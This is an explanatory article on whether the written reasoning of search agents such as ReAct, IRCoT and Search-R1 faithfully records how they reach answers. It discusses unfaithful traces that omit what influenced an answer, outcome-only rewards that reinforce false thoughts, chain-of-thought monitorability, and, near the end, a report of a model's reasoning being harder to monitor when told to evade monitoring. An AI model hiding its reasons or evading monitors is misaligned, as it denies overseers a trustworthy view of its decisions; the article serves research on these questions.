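# Reasoning traces in language models that search: faithful record or working plan

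## Multi-hop questions and what a trace contains

A language model answers many questions from memory, using what its weights retain from training. A program can connect the model to a search tool for facts that it lacks or that are out of date in its memory. The model writes a search query, the program runs it, and the results are added to the text the model reads before it writes again. A search agent is a model that decides for itself what to search for and when to stop, together with the program around it. ReAct, Self-Ask and IRCoT, three designs from 2022, have the model write a little reasoning between searches.

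A model's reasoning trace may only be a plan that helped it choose its next search, and a plan can do that without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The trace reads like such a description, so people who check answers are tempted to use it as one. The difference between a plan and a faithful record is clearest on multi-hop questions, the kind researchers built these systems to answer.

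### Why one search is often not enough

A multi-hop question is one that a reader can answer only by combining two or more facts, usually from different documents. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced IRCoT, gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a steel roller coaster at Walibi Holland, an amusement park in the Netherlands. A search using the words of the question finds the ride's page, which names the maker, Mack Rides, but not the country of manufacture. A second search, for Mack Rides, shows that the company has its headquarters in Waldkirch, Germany. A reader who stopped after the first search might wrongly answer the Netherlands.

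Mack Rides is the bridge entity here, meaning the person, place or thing that links one fact to the next but isn't named in the question. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. One example in the paper asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, and the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to find a bridge entity before taking the second step.

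The single search fails because search tools rank text by its similarity to the query, and a page about Mack Rides has little in common with a question about Lost Gravity. Longer chains make this worse. *HyperProve* (2026) discusses a question about the start date of the battle of the birthplace of the performer of *III*. The performer of that album is Stanton Moore, who was born in New Orleans, so the answer is the start date of the Battle of New Orleans. None of these names appears in the question. A rival system searched from the question's own terms, and "III", "battle" and "birthplace" led it to unrelated text.

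Some questions combine two facts but need only one search. "Which of these two people was born earlier?" names both people, so one search can find both pages. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) argues that the need for a second search depends on whether the question names the subject of the second passage. When it does not, nearly all the benefit of the first passage comes from the sentence that supplies the name. Without that sentence, retrieval fell by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points. Still, modern search tools find the second passage without the name more often than the word-overlap argument suggests. On MuSiQue, a dataset in which none of the questions tested named the second subject, a search with the question alone put the right second passage in the top five 64% of the time. Bacellar counted only questions for which the first passage had already been found, which probably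 makes the single search look more effective than it is.

A correct answer to a multi-hop question does not establish that the model took both steps. According to *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), only 27% of the HotpotQA bridge questions examined required more than one hop. Another 35% could be answered in one hop because the wrong paragraphs supplied with the right ones were weak decoys; often only one candidate was of the right type. Some of these would become true multi-hop questions in a search over all of Wikipedia.

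### The parts of a trace

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. For the roller coaster question, the model might write, "Mack Rides made Lost Gravity. Mack Rides is a German company. So the answer is Germany." Without a search tool, the model writes all of this from memory and may invent any part of it.

ReAct breaks up the chain and puts searches between the steps. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) expand the agent's set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. When the agent picks an action from *A*, the surrounding program executes a command and returns a result. When it picks from *L*, it produces a thought, which has no outside effect and is only added to the context *c*: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought).

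A run on the Lost Gravity question could look like this.

| Step | Part | Content | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | Find the maker of Lost Gravity, then the maker's country | Model |
| 2 | Action | Search, with the query "Lost Gravity" | Model |
| 3 | Observation | Steel roller coaster at Walibi Holland; manufacturer Mack Rides | Search tool |
| 4 | Thought | The maker is Mack Rides; its country is still missing | Model |
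| 5 | Action | Search, with the query "Mack Rides" | Model |
| 6 | Observation | German company with headquarters in Waldkirch | Search tool |
| 7 | Thought | Mack Rides is German, so the answer is Germany | Model |
| 8 | Action | Finish, with the answer "Germany" | Model |

An action is a command that the program executes, such as searching, opening a page or finishing. The query is the text sent to the search tool. An observation is what a tool returns, and the trace is the whole sequence from step 1 to step 8. The program can log every action and observation as it happens. A thought doesn't correspond to any event outside the model, so the log can only show that the model wrote it. Step 7 also makes a small, unstated assumption that the company made the ride where it has its headquarters, which neither observation establishes.

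### The compositionality gap

Why should a model write "Mack Rides" down at all, if it could hold the name internally and go straight to the country? One reason is that models are surprisingly bad at this. A model may correctly name the maker of a ride, and correctly name that maker's country, and then get the combined question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues, who also devised Self-Ask, named this the compositionality gap after tests on GPT-3. Among the cases where a model answers both single questions correctly, the gap is the share where it fails the combined one:

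gap = (both single answers right, combined answer wrong) ÷ (both single answers right)

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models. They used four tasks with 100 examples each, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country a park is in. The gap shrank with model size but did not close. It fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% across the OLMo 2 family. It did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

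Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This fits the idea that writing out the reasoning helps, but the evidence is weak because the models in each pair also differ in training, and OpenAI has not published the details of its training.

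Newer models still have this problem. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only chains for which the model knew every fact. The models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three much smaller models often stop at the bridge, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The same error here would be to answer "Mack Rides".

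One objection is that the measure mixes failures of reasoning with failures of knowledge. A model may have answered a single question correctly by luck, or know the fact only shakily, and later fail for that reason. *Composition Collapse* (2026) emphasizes this problem, which is a reason to be wary of reading any single percentage as a pure reasoning deficit. However, shaky knowledge cannot explain all of the failures, because the same paper reports that models trained with two different recipes had about equally stable knowledge of single facts, but their remaining failures to combine facts differed by more than 40 points.

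The cleanest evidence comes from invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. The models learned the single facts perfectly. They did well on new questions that combined facts when told to work step by step, but performed at chance level when told to answer at once. Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to use the bridge, "Hay", as both the output of one lookup and the input to another, and that an internal representation suited to output may not work as input. Once the model has written the name, it can read it back like any other word.

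Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on symbols. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished representation into an output word, and they failed whenever the second fact had never been part of a combined question in training. Performance improved sharply when the researchers altered the model to pass its internal state through the same layers twice. A large model gets a comparable second pass when it writes a name and reads it back, although applying a result from a toy model to a commercial one is a guess.

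A search agent also has a more ordinary reason to write down the bridge entity, since the search tool receives only text and the query has to contain the name. But in the run above, "Mack Rides" would appear in the observation at step 3 and the query at step 5 even without the thought at step 4. And when Detkov and colleagues put the needed facts into the prompt, under invented names and among decoys, the models answered 100% of two-hop questions with no written reasoning, though the best of them managed 29% at six hops. The gap is therefore a good reason to get the bridge entity into the context somewhere, but a weaker reason to think that the thought in particular helped.

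### Cause, disclosure and truth

People who ask whether a trace is "real" reasoning may be asking whether the thought caused the next step, whether the trace shows what influenced the answer, or whether the thought is true. These questions can have different answers for the same trace.

A thought in the trace can be true but have no effect. Suppose the model writes at step 4 that the maker is Mack Rides, and an experimenter deletes that sentence. If the model still searches for "Mack Rides" because the name is in the observation just above, it didn't need the sentence. Models can also skip the intermediate fact internally. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of this fact inside a Llama model while it answered two-hop questions, and in many correct answers they found none. When the model went from a film to its director's birth year, they rarely found the director. Their method could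 have missed a signal in some other form, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model used the intermediate fact to reach a correct answer.

Khot and colleagues asked GPT-3, without any search, for the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong. It wrote that her husband was King Gojong and that Gojong's father was Heungseon Daewongun, whom it gave as the answer. Her husband was in fact King Heonjong. The false statement about her husband apparently affected the answer, which follows from it, and Khot and colleagues describe such early errors as derailing the rest of the chain. A strict test of whether the statement caused the wrong answer would be to correct it and run the model again.

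A trace can be true and affect what the model does, yet omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose the user adds to the Lost Gravity question that a friend thinks the answer is Germany. The model writes its thought about Mack Rides, runs the search because of it, and answers "Germany". If we change the friend's guess to Austria and the answer becomes "Austria" while the searches and pages stay the same, the friend's remark was influencing the answer. Both traces would show a sensible search, and neither would mention the friend.

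A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the thoughts before it are true. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct runs with correct answers and found invented reasoning or facts in three of them (6%). The figure was 14% for chain of thought without search. These percentages don't measure whether the accurate thoughts affected what the model did, or whether they left anything out.

A thought is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the action or the answer, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. If a model wrongly writes that another firm, Intamin, built Lost Gravity, and searches for Intamin for that reason, its thought is false but faithfully reports why it searched. In the story of the friend, the sentence about Mack Rides is true and most readers would accept it as the reason for the answer, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't report what produced the answer.

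Someone who treats the reasoning as a *working plan* cares mainly about whether it steers the next step, and doesn't assume that it reports the model's inner process. The plan should also be accurate, because a false one sends the search to the wrong page. It can leave out the friend's remark and still be a good plan, though someone who wants a record could not accept that omission.

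## How ReAct, Self-Ask, IRCoT and trained search agents work

A thought can guide a search only if it affects the text sent to the search tool, and search agents get that text in different ways. In IRCoT, the program sends the model's latest sentence of reasoning unchanged. In Self-Ask, the program sends a question that the model writes. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then a separate query, and the program does not require the two to agree.

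ReAct, Self-Ask and IRCoT rely on prompting. Researchers put a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues in the same format without any change to its weights. Since 2025 researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to search. The model attempts many questions, and a training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

### ReAct

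ReAct dates from October 2022. For questions about Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues put three commands in the action set *A*:

- *search*, followed by a page title, returns the first five sentences of that page. If no page has the title, it returns the names of five similar pages.
- *lookup*, followed by a string, returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser.
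- *finish*, followed by an answer, ends the run.

The run ends when the model issues *finish* or has taken seven steps, each with a thought, a command and its result. Allowing more steps didn't improve performance, and only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers used all seven.

The query is the title or string that follows the command word. The search tool never receives the thought.

Yao and colleagues made the search tool weak on purpose. It mostly finds pages by their exact titles, so the model has to work out in words what to look up, as a person using Wikipedia might. On the Lost Gravity question, the model must write the title "Mack Rides" before it can read anything about the company. A modern search engine might find the page from a vaguer query, so explicit reasoning may help less with better tools.

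The worked examples also shape how the thoughts read. Yao and colleagues picked six HotpotQA training questions at random and wrote out complete runs by hand, typing their thoughts alongside their actions. The model imitates these runs, which is partly why its thoughts resemble a person's account of a decision. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence about how the model chose its command.

The main tests used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer exactly after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capitalisation. FEVER is a dataset of claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

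| Method | Searches Wikipedia | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority answer of 21 sampled chains | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Commands without thoughts | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Sampled chains, with ReAct as fallback | Sometimes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, with sampled chains as fallback | Yes | 35.1 | 62.0 |

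On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 1.7 points higher with thoughts than with commands alone, but it still scored below chain of thought without search, and slightly below answering immediately. Yao and colleagues attribute this to uninformative search results and the rigid format, which seemed to make the model reason less flexibly. All of these scores were far below the 67.5% that specialised, trained systems had reached by then. On FEVER, where a claim may be wrong in one small detail, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points.

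The best HotpotQA score came from combining ReAct with sampled chains of thought. If ReAct fails to finish within seven steps, the model writes 21 chains without searching, and the program takes the most common answer. This fallback changes how a reader should treat the trace, because the searches and observations from the unfinished ReAct run play no part in the answer the user receives. The other combination samples the chains first and runs ReAct only if the most common answer gets less than half of the votes.

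Thoughts made a bigger difference outside question answering. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks that can take more than 50 steps, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 40% with thoughts and 30% without. Yao and colleagues saw the agent without thoughts lose track of its place in the household games. A short plan probably helps less when a question needs only two searches.

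The ReAct paper also describes training smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods compared on models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. After this training it was the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. The final answer was the only criterion for including a run, and later search agents relied on that criterion much more heavily.

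### Self-Ask

Self-Ask makes the model break a question into simpler ones. Khot and colleagues, who compare Self-Ask with IRCoT, say the model writes the subquestions and a program answers each one through Google's search service.

On the Lost Gravity question, the model might begin with the follow-up question "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?" The program sends it to Google, gets the intermediate answer "Mack Rides", and adds that to the context. The model then writes "In what country is Mack Rides based?", receives "Germany", and produces its final answer.

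In Self-Ask, the model's follow-up question is also the search query, so a reader of the trace knows exactly what the program searched for. But the question doesn't include the model's reason for asking it, which the reader has to infer.

An intermediate answer also contains less to check than a passage does. "Mack Rides" includes no evidence, and if it is wrong, the next question will be about the wrong company. Khot and colleagues point out that Self-Ask depends on a system that can answer single-hop questions reliably. With GPT-3, Self-Ask's answers exactly matched the reference on 40.1% of questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions built from Wikipedia, and on 15.2% of the two-hop questions in MuSiQue.

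### IRCoT

IRCoT, from December 2022, removes the separate query altogether. It works as follows:

1. The program searches with the original question and collects a few paragraphs.
2. The model reads the question, all the paragraphs so far and its own earlier sentences, and continues its chain of thought. The program keeps the first new sentence and deletes anything after it.
3. The program sends that sentence to the search tool, word for word, and adds the results to the collection.
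4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains the phrase "answer is:" or the model has taken eight reasoning steps. The collection can hold at most 15 paragraphs.
5. A separate reader, which is the same language model with a different prompt, answers the question from the collected paragraphs.

The Lost Gravity question is one of the examples for which Khot and colleagues wrote the reasoning by hand. A model that followed that reasoning would first write that Mack Rides manufactured the ride. That whole sentence would go to the search tool, BM25, a standard method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. "Mack Rides" is the part likely to bring up the company's page. The model would then read the page and write that Mack Rides is a German company.

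If the program kept the extra sentences, the model might state the maker, the country and the answer in one go, guessing at two of them. Keeping only the first sentence gives the model a chance to read about each fact before stating the next. The resulting chain looks like continuous reasoning, but the program assembled it from the first sentences of several attempts.

IRCoT uses a reasoning sentence as a search query even when the sentence is false. Without search, GPT-3 wrongly named King Gojong as Queen Hyojeong's husband. In an IRCoT run, that sentence would have directed the search toward King Gojong, though the queen's name in it might still have retrieved the right page. With IRCoT, GPT-3 actually named the right husband and answered the question correctly.

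IRCoT can write two chains of thought for one answer. The first guides the search, and with GPT-3, the reader (the step that answers the question from the retrieved paragraphs) then writes a new one. With Flan-T5, a family of smaller Google models, the reader writes only an answer. Khot and colleagues tried taking the answer directly from the first chain, but this usually lowered the score. For GPT-3 on MuSiQue, it fell from 36.5 to 31.5.

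Because the two chains are separate, they could be records of different things. The program copies sentences from the search chain to use as queries, but the reader doesn't see those sentences, so they affect the answer only through the paragraphs they retrieve. The reader's chain comes directly before the answer and may influence it, but has no effect on the searches. Someone who sees only the reader's chain could easily mistake it for the reasoning that guided the search.

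Khot and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 questions from each of four datasets. Retrieval recall is the share of needed paragraphs that the search retrieved. Answer F1, scored from 0 to 100, gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The GPT-3 results follow.

| Dataset | Recall gain over one search (points) | F1, no search | F1, one search | F1, IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
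| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

Both retrieval methods could return up to 15 paragraphs, so the gain didn't come from a higher limit on text. On IIRC, where each question comes with a passage that leaves out some of the information needed, recall rose by 21 points but answer scores hardly changed. GPT-3 did best there with no search, and Khot and colleagues suspect that it had already learned much of the material in training.

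These results are good evidence that several searches beat one on multi-hop questions. They are weaker evidence that writing reasoning sentences helps, because no version in the comparison searched repeatedly using only names. Searching for "Mack Rides" might have worked as well as searching with a sentence about Mack Rides. Even a Flan-T5 model with 0.2 billion parameters improved recall when it wrote the sentences, although its final answers didn't improve. Recall may have improved because a query needs little more than the right name, which even a weak reasoner can often copy from a retrieved paragraph.

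The searches were also easier than they would be on the web. For MuSiQue, the tool searched about 139,000 paragraphs that came with the dataset's questions, and for HotpotQA it searched 5.2 million.

IRCoT's exact match on HotpotQA was 49.3%, compared with ReAct's best of 35.1%. On 2WikiMultihopQA it reached 57.7%, compared with 40.1% for Self-Ask. Khot and colleagues warn that these aren't like-for-like comparisons, since the language models, search tools and question samples all differed. The ranking is therefore little evidence of whether sending a full sentence is better than writing a separate query.

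### Training on correct answers

A prompted model copies a format from a few examples and has had no practice at using the search tool. Researchers could train it on many good runs, but someone has to produce them. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a way to avoid this. The training data then consists only of questions and reference answers, and the model learns by trial and error how to get from the question to the answer.

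In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this to Qwen2.5, a family of small open-weight models. A run has four kinds of text, each in its own tags: thoughts in *think*, queries in *search*, observations in *information* and the final answer in *answer*. In the prompt, Jin and colleagues tell the model to reason each time it receives new information, but otherwise prescribe only the format, because they wanted any search strategy to emerge from training.

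The program lets the model write until it closes a *search* or *answer* tag, or stops. If the model has written a query, the program sends it to the search tool, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. If the model has written an answer, the run ends. A run can include at most four actions.

If the model stops without a valid query or answer, the program inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. They are in the first person and appear in the trace like other reasoning, but the model didn't write them. Anyone reading such a trace as the model's account of itself would need to know which words came from the program.

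| Method | What the model writes before a search | Text sent to the search tool | What comes back | Source of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A thought and a command | The title or string in the command | Up to five sentences, or a list of titles | The *finish* command |
| Self-Ask | A follow-up question | The same question | A short answer | The end of the run |
| IRCoT | One sentence of reasoning | The same sentence | Several paragraphs | A separate reader |
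| Search-R1 | A thought and a query | The text in the *search* tags | Three passages | The text in the *answer* tags |

### What the reward depends on

The reward for a Search-R1 run is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = EM(*a*, *a*\*)

where *x* is the question, *y* is the whole run, *a* is the text in the *answer* tags and *a*\* is the reference answer. EM is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. Nothing else about the run enters the reward.

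On the Lost Gravity question, a run that finds Mack Rides, reads its page and answers "Germany" scores 1. A run also scores 1 if it answers "Germany" after naming the wrong German maker, or guesses "Germany" without searching. A run with flawless searches that answers "Waldkirch, Germany" scores 0 if the reference is just "Germany".

Training changes the model's weights to increase

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

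The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model *π* drifts from a reference model *π*₀. The penalty discourages strange text to some extent, but Jin and colleagues set its weight *β* to only 0.001.

The reward arrives once, at the end, and the training method has to spread it over everything the model wrote. By default Search-R1 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network estimates, at each point in a run, how much reward is still to come. Text becomes more likely if the run turned out better than the estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. An alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without the second network. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets a score for how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

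*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

All the text the model wrote in attempt *i* gets the same score *A*ᵢ. If a successful attempt contains a good query and a false thought, training makes both more likely.

Over many runs, the reward still favours useful thoughts. If writing "I need the maker's country" tends to produce better queries, runs with that thought will succeed more often, and training will reinforce it. The reward neither favours nor discourages a false thought that doesn't affect the answer. It is therefore a direct reason to expect thoughts that work as plans, but a reason to expect faithful thoughts only where faithfulness also helps the model answer correctly.

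Retrieved passages need separate treatment, because they are part of the run but the model didn't write them. Jin and colleagues exclude them from the calculation, so that training doesn't push the model to imitate Wikipedia. This made a large difference. Without the exclusion, exact match on HotpotQA fell from 0.433 to 0.325. (Jin and colleagues report exact match as a fraction, so 0.433 means 43.3%.)

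*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar agent with a slightly more forgiving reward. The reward is the answer's F1 score, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. A run whose answer shares no words with the reference still earns 0.1 if it uses the tags correctly, regardless of what the thought between them contains.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Correctness* that rewards of this kind do not check whether the thought justifies the query, whether the next thought uses what the search returned, or whether the last thought supports the answer. They tested Search-R1 and ReSearch on all three points, found room for improvement, and designed additional rewards to cover them.

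An example from Jin and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret a trained model's thoughts. The question was in which city and state the singer behind a fragrance named Curious was born. A model trained in the same way as Search-R1 but without a search tool guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 searched for the fragrance, found Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and read that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then had the complete answer but ran another search, for the location of "McComb, Mississippi".

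Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as the model verifying its conclusion. The thought before it gives a different reason: "I need to find out which city and state that is." That reads more like confusion, since the model had just written down both. The new page described the town and, in the part that Jin and colleagues print, did not mention Spears, so it could not have confirmed where she was born. The trace shows that the model ran an unnecessary third search, but it doesn't settle why.

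### How much the training helped

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with other methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The scores are exact match.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| One search, then answer | 0.299 | 0.235 | 0.058 |
| IRCoT | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.072 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 0.242 | 0.273 | 0.083 |
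| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.382 | 0.196 |

Neither search nor training alone accounts for Search-R1's result. On HotpotQA, a model that searched once without training scored 0.299, and one trained without search scored 0.242. Search-R1 had some advantage on HotpotQA because its training data included questions from that dataset, but it also led on the other two datasets, which were not in its training data. The model searched more often as training went on.

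The gap between Search-R1 and IRCoT is too large to accept as reported. IRCoT scored lower on HotpotQA than answering directly, which is odd given how well it had done with GPT-3. When Chen and colleagues ran IRCoT on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, it scored 30.3%, more than twice the earlier score, and answering after a single search scored 31.9%. They used a different implementation and retrieved five passages per search instead of three.

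Exact match also seems to penalise IRCoT for its phrasing, since a longer answer can be right and still fail to match the reference. When Chen and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers for correctness, IRCoT scored 52.1%, ahead of one search at 49.6%.

The comparison is also uneven because the Search-R1 score of 0.433 comes from a base model, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions. The prompted methods used the instruction-following version, since base models couldn't follow their prompts. When Jin and colleagues trained the instruction-following version, it reached 0.370 on HotpotQA.

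ReSearch gives better evidence that the advantage is real. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on MuSiQue, yet its instruction-following version scored 43.5% on HotpotQA. Under more lenient grading, it scored 63.6%, compared with 52.1% for IRCoT. Training on correct answers clearly made small models better at searching, but a gain of 11 to 13 points over IRCoT is a more believable estimate than the 30 points in Jin and colleagues' table.

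### Search agents in 2026

The ReAct loop is still in use. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open-weight models through the same ReAct program, which had commands to search and to open a document. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. A run could last up to 128 turns, compared with seven steps in the original ReAct experiments.

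Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The most accurate agent searched the least, with a median of 14 searches per question, and the least accurate searched the most, with a median of 33. Accuracy rose with the share of relevant documents that an agent found. The correlation was 0.99, but six agents are too few to put much weight on this figure. On the same question, agents that found the key documents usually answered correctly, and agents that missed them almost never did.

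Successful runs tended to find their evidence early and stop soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones kept searching and found little. A long trace with many searches is therefore a poor sign that the answer is well supported.

Some of these agents also depart from the pattern of one query per thought. GLM 5.1 sent an average of 1.87 queries each time it searched. A single thought may therefore come before several queries, and a reader has to work out which of them it was meant to explain.

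The leading models do much better on the original BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the open web. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives scores for four systems. R&D World (2026) reports results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and ProPakistani reports them for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | BrowseComp score (%) | Reported by |
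|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 | R&D World |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | ProPakistani |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | OpenAI |

Differences of about a point on BrowseComp mean little. ProPakistani lists Claude Fable 5 at 88.0, slightly above OpenAI's figure for the same model. The best systems now answer around nine questions in ten, so the benchmark no longer separates them well. On DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 95.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 94.2.

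Some of the techniques that raise these scores also make a trace harder to read. Claude Mythos 5 scores more than five points higher when it works as several agents, but its reasoning and searches are spread over several runs. A reader may have to follow a fact from one agent to another to find its source.

A related problem is that the text of a long run can exceed what the model can read at once. Programs then shorten or remove older material, which is called context management. LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results, lists a Kimi score of 91.2 and, separately, 90.4 without context management. The effect on accuracy is small, but a complete log may include passages that were no longer in the model's context when it wrote its answer.

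OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

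## The case for reading the trace as a record

Yao and colleagues wanted ReAct to be interpretable as well as to give better answers. They argued that people could "inspect reasoning traces to understand the decision basis of model actions." On this view, when the model writes "The maker is Mack Rides; its country is still missing" and then searches for Mack Rides, the sentence gives the reason for the search. A ReAct trace also separates observations from thoughts, so a reader can see which facts came from Wikipedia and which from the model's memory.

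### Correcting an agent by editing a thought

Yao and colleagues also argued that a person could correct the agent during a run by editing its thoughts. Their example comes from ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks. The agent failed a task after writing a false sentence in one of its thoughts. When a person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Yao and colleagues describe such editing as a way to "modify the model's internal belief".

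The example shows that the agent's later actions depended on the text in its context. It is weaker evidence that the original thoughts reported the agent's reasons, because a model can follow a sentence someone else wrote even if its own sentences are unfaithful. The person also removed the false sentence and added hints in the same run, so the hints alone may have caused the agent's recovery. This was a single game, and Yao and colleagues left systematic tests to later work.

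"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. In one version of the agent, the thoughts could only break down the goal and name the current subgoal. With its best prompt, this version succeeded in 53% of games, compared with 71% for full ReAct. The richer thoughts evidently helped, but a good working plan would help in the same way.

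### Errors in 200 runs

The 50 correct ReAct runs described earlier came from a set of 200 HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues sorted by hand. The set also included 50 ReAct runs with wrong answers, as well as 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs that used chain of thought without search.

| Final answer | What they found in the run | ReAct (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
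| Correct | Invented reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong | Invented reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
| Wrong | Reasoning error | 47 | 16 |
| Wrong | Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Wrong | Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29 | 28 |

Among the correct answers, the difference is three runs against seven, which could easily be chance. Among the wrong answers it is far too large for that. More than half of the failures without search involved invention, and none of ReAct's did. (The ReAct figures for wrong answers are probably approximate, since 47% of 50 runs would be 23.5 runs.)

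ReAct made more reasoning errors instead. In one common pattern, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and commands. Yao and colleagues suspect this happened because the program always picked the most likely next word. If so, a reader could see from the trace that the model was repeating itself, but not why.

Reading the runs also exposed a problem with the benchmark. One question asked for the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. ReAct found the new figure, which didn't match the outdated reference answer.

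The labels are good evidence that searching made the thoughts better grounded, meaning their claims were more often true, but not that the thoughts were faithful. Yao and colleagues could check the thoughts only against Wikipedia, not against what happened inside the model.

### Why a model may have to write a step down

The compositionality gap gives a better argument for the record view. If a model can't combine two facts without writing down the bridge entity that links them, the text is part of the computation and not just a description the model adds afterwards.

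Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base this argument on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a result from a high layer in a low one, the model has to write it as text and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. They write that on hard enough tasks, "Transformers must use chain of thought as a form of working memory."

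On the Lost Gravity question, a model might work out "Mack Rides" in a high layer but store the company's country in a lower one. It would then have to write the name before it could look up the country. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation on a Llama model with invented facts. They put the facts in the right order by training the lower layers on the first fact of each pair and the higher layers on the second. The model still could not combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Layer order therefore cannot fully explain failures on two-hop questions, even if the argument holds for much longer chains.

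Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, extend the argument to tasks in which the number of steps isn't known in advance. They describe such a task as a series of states:

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

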